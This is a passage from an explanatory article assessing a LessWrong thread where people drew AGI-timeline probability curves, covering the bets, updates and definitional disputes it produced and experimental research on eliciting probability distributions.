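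*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a related reason to expect the median to be later than the mode. Wars, crises and regulation can delay AI by more than a hardware breakthrough can speed it up. A story without such surprises may therefore be the most likely single story and still have AI arriving too early. MIRI put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the modal story and around 2030 or 2031 in the median story.

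In January 2026, *The Guardian* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. The AI Futures Project replied that the newspapers had compared its old mode with a different kind of number, the date its new model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of the model's full range of results. The website also displayed Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters took them for Kokotajlo's. The group acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo's new distribution had its median at the end of 2030. It still peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then.

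## How well did the thread work as a way of eliciting forecasts?

Ngo concluded from the thread that a common template makes disagreements easy to find, and that seeing other people's curves leads some participants to change their own. She also thought that leaving AGI undefined had worked "surprisingly well". Her claim about the template has the most support in the thread, because one commenter used two of the curves to work out a bet.

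### Turning a disagreement into a bet

The commenter compared Kokotajlo's curve with Martin's and looked for the earliest date by which they differed substantially. Kokotajlo put 39% on AGI before 2030 and Martin put 5%, so the commenter set the odds at the average, 22%. Martin would pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay Martin $22 if it didn't. Each of them should have found this attractive by his own probabilities:

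Kokotajlo's expected gain: 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22 = $17

Martin's expected gain: 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78 = $17

Setting a bet's odds at the average of the two probabilities gives both people the same expected gain. The gap between the probabilities here is 34 percentage points, so when the stakes add up to $100, each person expects to win half of that, or $17. Nobody could have calculated this if Martin had only written that early AGI was very unlikely.

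Martin accepted, but Kokotajlo objected that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less need for money. To him the bet was a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing, an expected loss of about $13. He had partly solved this problem in another bet on the same subject, for which Jonas Vollmer had agreed to lend him his possible winnings in advance. Kokotajlo would repay the loan with interest in 2030 if he lost, and the other bettor would repay it if he won. Kokotajlo thought this still amounted to borrowing at a high interest rate. He never accepted Martin's bet in the thread, so it seems not to have gone ahead.

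They would also have had to agree on what counted as AGI. Kokotajlo's argument was about transformative AI, whereas Martin required an agent that could plan. Some of the 34-point gap may therefore reflect different definitions, which readers can't tell from two curves on a graph.

Pace and Kokotajlo learned more about their disagreement by combining a graph with a conversation. Kokotajlo thought their forecasts were similar until Pace plotted them together, and then realised he had been looking at an outdated version of Pace's. Pace saw from the graph that Kokotajlo gave much more probability to the next ten years, and much less to worlds where the current approach works but takes longer. They then discussed whether AGI would require a huge engineering project, a reason for the difference that the curves didn't show.

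### What changed people's minds

Ngo counted two updates in the comments, by Pace and Perez, and knew of several more that people hadn't posted there. Pace first gave 30% to a stable state without AGI. After the commenter Adele Lopez objected, he cut the figure to 15%, which now also included catastrophes. He had also noticed that he had mistakenly put some probability in 2080–2100 that he meant to put after 2100.

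Perez raised his probability of AGI after 2100 or never from 5% to 15% after feedback from Adam Gleave.

Neither case shows that the graphs prompted the feedback. Lopez objected to a number in Pace's written list, which would have been there even if Pace had posted no curve. Gleave's feedback on the shape of Perez's forecast was an argument about how often breakthroughs happen. Ngo's explanation partly allows for this, since she credited the bins as well as the graphs, on the grounds that people usually tied each bin to an assumption that others could dispute.

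The graph clearly influenced Ngo in a later exchange. After he redrew Perez's forecast without Elicit's smoothing, he thought a flat line ending abruptly in 2100 looked odd and arbitrary, and he came to prefer datscilly's declining curve. He then worried that the new combination counted some routes to AGI twice, since datscilly's rule already allowed for AGI from existing methods.

A curve can also commit people to beliefs they haven't considered. One reader asked Kokotajlo whether he really gave AGI such a low chance of ever arriving if it hadn't arrived by 2040. Kokotajlo had never stated that probability, but he estimated from his graph that it was about 30%. He thought this might be too low, then decided it felt about right, partly because computer chips might stop improving so rapidly.

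Most participants didn't report changing their forecasts. Kokotajlo first said he could probably be talked out of his position fairly easily, but later said he had thought about it a fair amount and expected only small updates. The organisers had no comparison group, such as people who discussed the same arguments without seeing any curves, so they couldn't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway.

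### Leaving AGI undefined

Some readers wanted a more precise question. One reader couldn't tell what "human-level AGI" meant or why the moment it is switched on should matter, and proposed asking when worldwide economic growth would reach 30% a year. Another compared the thread unfavourably with a carefully specified question on Metaculus, arguing that precise predictions are more useful because they are easier to prove wrong.

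A defender of the vague question replied that it made forecasting easier, because people could state beliefs they already had, whereas a very specific question might stop them from answering. The defender also argued that choosing a definition at the start could cut off useful discussion of why people define AGI differently, and that much of the value of a public forecast comes from the conversation that follows it.

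The thread did produce that kind of information. Readers could tell from Dettmers's comment about looser definitions, for example, that he and Perez disagreed less about AI than their curves suggested. But the mixture averaged the two curves as if both described the same event.

Vagueness also makes forecasts hard to score. Rohin Shah chose to forecast transformative AI because he found it more concrete than AGI, but he still had to decide when it would count as having arrived. He initially leaned towards the date training finishes, then switched to the date people see the economic impact. Those dates could be years apart, and a forecaster who hasn't chosen between them can claim success on either one.

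A precise definition helps with scoring but doesn't remove the effects of wording. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers asked separately about automating every task and every occupation. The questions are nearly equivalent, but Adamczewski notes that the original analysis gave medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. If one group had answered the first question and another group the second, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a deep disagreement about AI.

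Ngo suggested that the next step should be to agree more on which interpretation of AGI to forecast. An open question is a reasonable way to find out what people mean by AGI, but anyone who wants to combine or score their forecasts has to settle on a definition first.

### Bins, smoothing and tails

The template introduced some errors. One reader noticed that one forecaster's curve fell almost to nothing by 2080, which implied that if AGI hadn't arrived by then, it probably never would. The reader suspected that the forecaster didn't believe this and had just used too few bins. Someone with a clear opinion about the next 30 years can quickly fill in two or three bins and accept whatever curve results for the later decades.

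Elicit's smoothing was harder to notice. The slope it added to Perez's curve probably explains why his posted median, 2046, was about seven years earlier than his stated probabilities imply. That gap is about as large as the change he made on purpose when he adopted datscilly's curve.

Another participant wanted Elicit to turn beliefs about smaller questions into a final distribution, because they had to do some of that conversion by intuition. Ngo suggested a template for this, in which forecasters would estimate how likely each assumption was, draw a curve for each one and let software add them up. This would have preserved Perez's flat section and let readers dispute his 25% for existing methods separately from his dates.

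Nuño Sempere, another participant, thought the curves generally had tails that were too short, since AI research had gone through long slumps before and could do so again. He also thought their peaks were too sharp. A specific model of AI progress may give a narrow range of dates, but the model may be wrong, so he expected a forecast that drew on several models to be wider and more accurate.

### Experiments on eliciting distributions

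Some evidence suggests that filling in bins makes people less overconfident. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the range of possible answers into intervals and had people assign a probability to each. They calculated a 90% range from each person's answers and compared it with the range people gave when asked directly. If people judged their uncertainty correctly, about 90% of the ranges would contain the true value.

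| What people estimated | Participants | True value in range, from interval probabilities | True value in range, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 103 | 88% | 74% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC a month later | 116 | 74% | 29% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 77% | 54% |

The improvement came from people judging their uncertainty better, since the midpoints of their ranges were no closer to the truth. In the experiment on presidents, people gave wider ranges when asked directly after assigning probabilities to intervals, averaging 20.8 years instead of 15.6. Haran and colleagues concluded that the method had made people consider more possibilities.

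Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, proposed a less encouraging explanation. People shown a row of boxes may feel they should put something in most of them, even if they think some of the outcomes are impossible. Their ranges would then widen without their becoming any less confident.

To test this, Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments that measured everyone's confidence the same way. In one, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then assigned probabilities to eight intervals, others gave a 90% range, and a third group did neither. Everyone rated their confidence in their original prediction and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet on it that could pay 40 cents. Across the ten experiments, giving a full distribution sometimes had no effect on confidence but usually raised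 it, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. In a further study, Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce Haran and colleagues' finding that people give wider ranges after giving a full distribution.

This is evidence against the idea that drawing a curve makes people more open-minded. A LessWrong user who came to the thread expecting AGI in the 2030s may have left more certain of it. But the experiments used sports results and other people's preferences, and didn't include the public criticism that followed each forecast on LessWrong. Elicit also let participants choose their own bins and skip the step of considering each period separately, which neither set of experiments did.

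The choice of bins can also change the answer. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people tend to start by dividing probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe two of the experiments in detail in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*.

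In one experiment, members of a professional society for decision analysts forecast how many members it would have in five years. When "more than 1,000" was one of five categories, the median answer gave it 12%. When four of the five categories covered numbers above 1,000, they got 27% together. In the other experiment, business students forecast two stock indexes. They gave the Jakarta index a 25% chance of closing at 4,000 or below when that was one of four categories, and 75% when it was split into three of the four. Dividing the probability equally among the categories would produce exactly these answers. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the corresponding figures were 25% and 50%, so knowledge reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

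Elicit's single bin for "after 2100 or never" covered very different possibilities, including slow progress, a permanent ban and the collapse of civilisation. Fox and Clemen's result suggests that people would have given these more probability in total if each had had its own bin, so the thread's 20% for AGI after 2100 or never depends partly on how Elicit divided up the possibilities. Perez's revision fits this pattern, because he reached his new 15% by adding up three separate reasons. The 15% could still be right, and his earlier 5% may have been too low because he hadn't thought through the reasons.

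### Comparison with the survey of AI researchers

The AI Impacts survey collected much less from each person. Researchers entered three numbers, and the original analysts later fitted a smooth curve to them, which the researchers never saw. The curve was a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through any two of the points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found one researcher who had given a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%.

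He then refitted the data with curves that matched all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the survey was so large that no single respondent had much influence. The thread had only fourteen forecasts, so a badly drawn curve could affect the combined result more. But its participants could inspect and correct their own curves, although Perez didn't notice the slope in his until later.

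The survey also shows how much forecasts depend on whether people start from a date or a probability. The organisers asked half of the researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and the median answer was 20. They asked the other half for the probability at fixed numbers of years, and the median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. Elicit let people start from either a date or a probability, because they filled in both for each bin. Nobody recorded which one each participant started from, so it isn't possible to correct for the difference.

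### Independence

The participants were LessWrong users who chose to post, so their forecasts may not represent the site's readers, let alone AI researchers. They could also read earlier answers before writing their own. One said that other commenters, especially Dettmers, had influenced their quick estimate. Another used three categories similar to Pace's. Sempere started from datscilly's curve, partly because he had worked with datscilly and trusted him. He then moved probability away from the first five years, partly because even Kokotajlo's forecast peaked around 2025.

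Drawing on datscilly's reasoning was a sensible way for Sempere to forecast, and he criticised other participants for not taking enough account of each other. The problem is that averaging the forecasts then counts datscilly's reasoning twice. Averaging works well when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake they copied from each other. The same problem affects Ngo's point that readers can learn from how many people hold an opinion. Several participants thought scaling up GPT-3 might lead to AGI, but this is weaker evidence if some of them got the idea from the thread.

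Perez suggested that each participant record one forecast before seeing anyone else's, and then a second that took the others into account. The first set would be suitable for averaging, and the difference between the two would show how much people had changed their minds. The organisers could also have shown some participants only the written arguments, to find out whether the graphs had caused the change.

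### Later exercises

In LessWrong's November 2020 follow-up, "AGI Predictions", readers clicked on a scale to give a probability for each question on a list, instead of drawing a curve. The organisers defined AGI as a unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Three of the questions were about whether AGI would come from deep learning with small variations, from one to three more insights of similar importance, or from more than three. Many of the August forecasts had relied on assumptions about this, and the new format let every reader give a probability for them.

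The more specific questions had problems too. One asked about a doubling of "world GDP growth" when the organisers meant world GDP, and they added a corrected version after people had already answered. A reader wondered what counted as an insight as important as deep learning. Another pointed out that four of the questions were linked, so any three answers determined the fourth. That reader's intuitive answer to the last one was 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%. Separate questions allow this kind of inconsistency, whereas a single curve always gives consistent probabilities for different dates.

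The August forecasts may become hard to study in detail, because Elicit is now a different product. Some people copied their percentiles or a screenshot into the thread, but others posted little more than a link to a snapshot, so readers can see their exact forecasts only while that link works.

Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Like the thread's participants, they had chosen to take part, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For each of five tests of AI ability, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% did, and the median forecast of $16 billion was far below the actual $30.4 billion.

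People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster improvement on the tests than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The average score was −0.014 for the group with short timelines and +0.059 for the group with long ones, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This makes it harder to use short-term accuracy to decide whose AGI timeline deserves more weight. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree about next year's test results and still disagree about AGI by decades, if one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of progress towards it.
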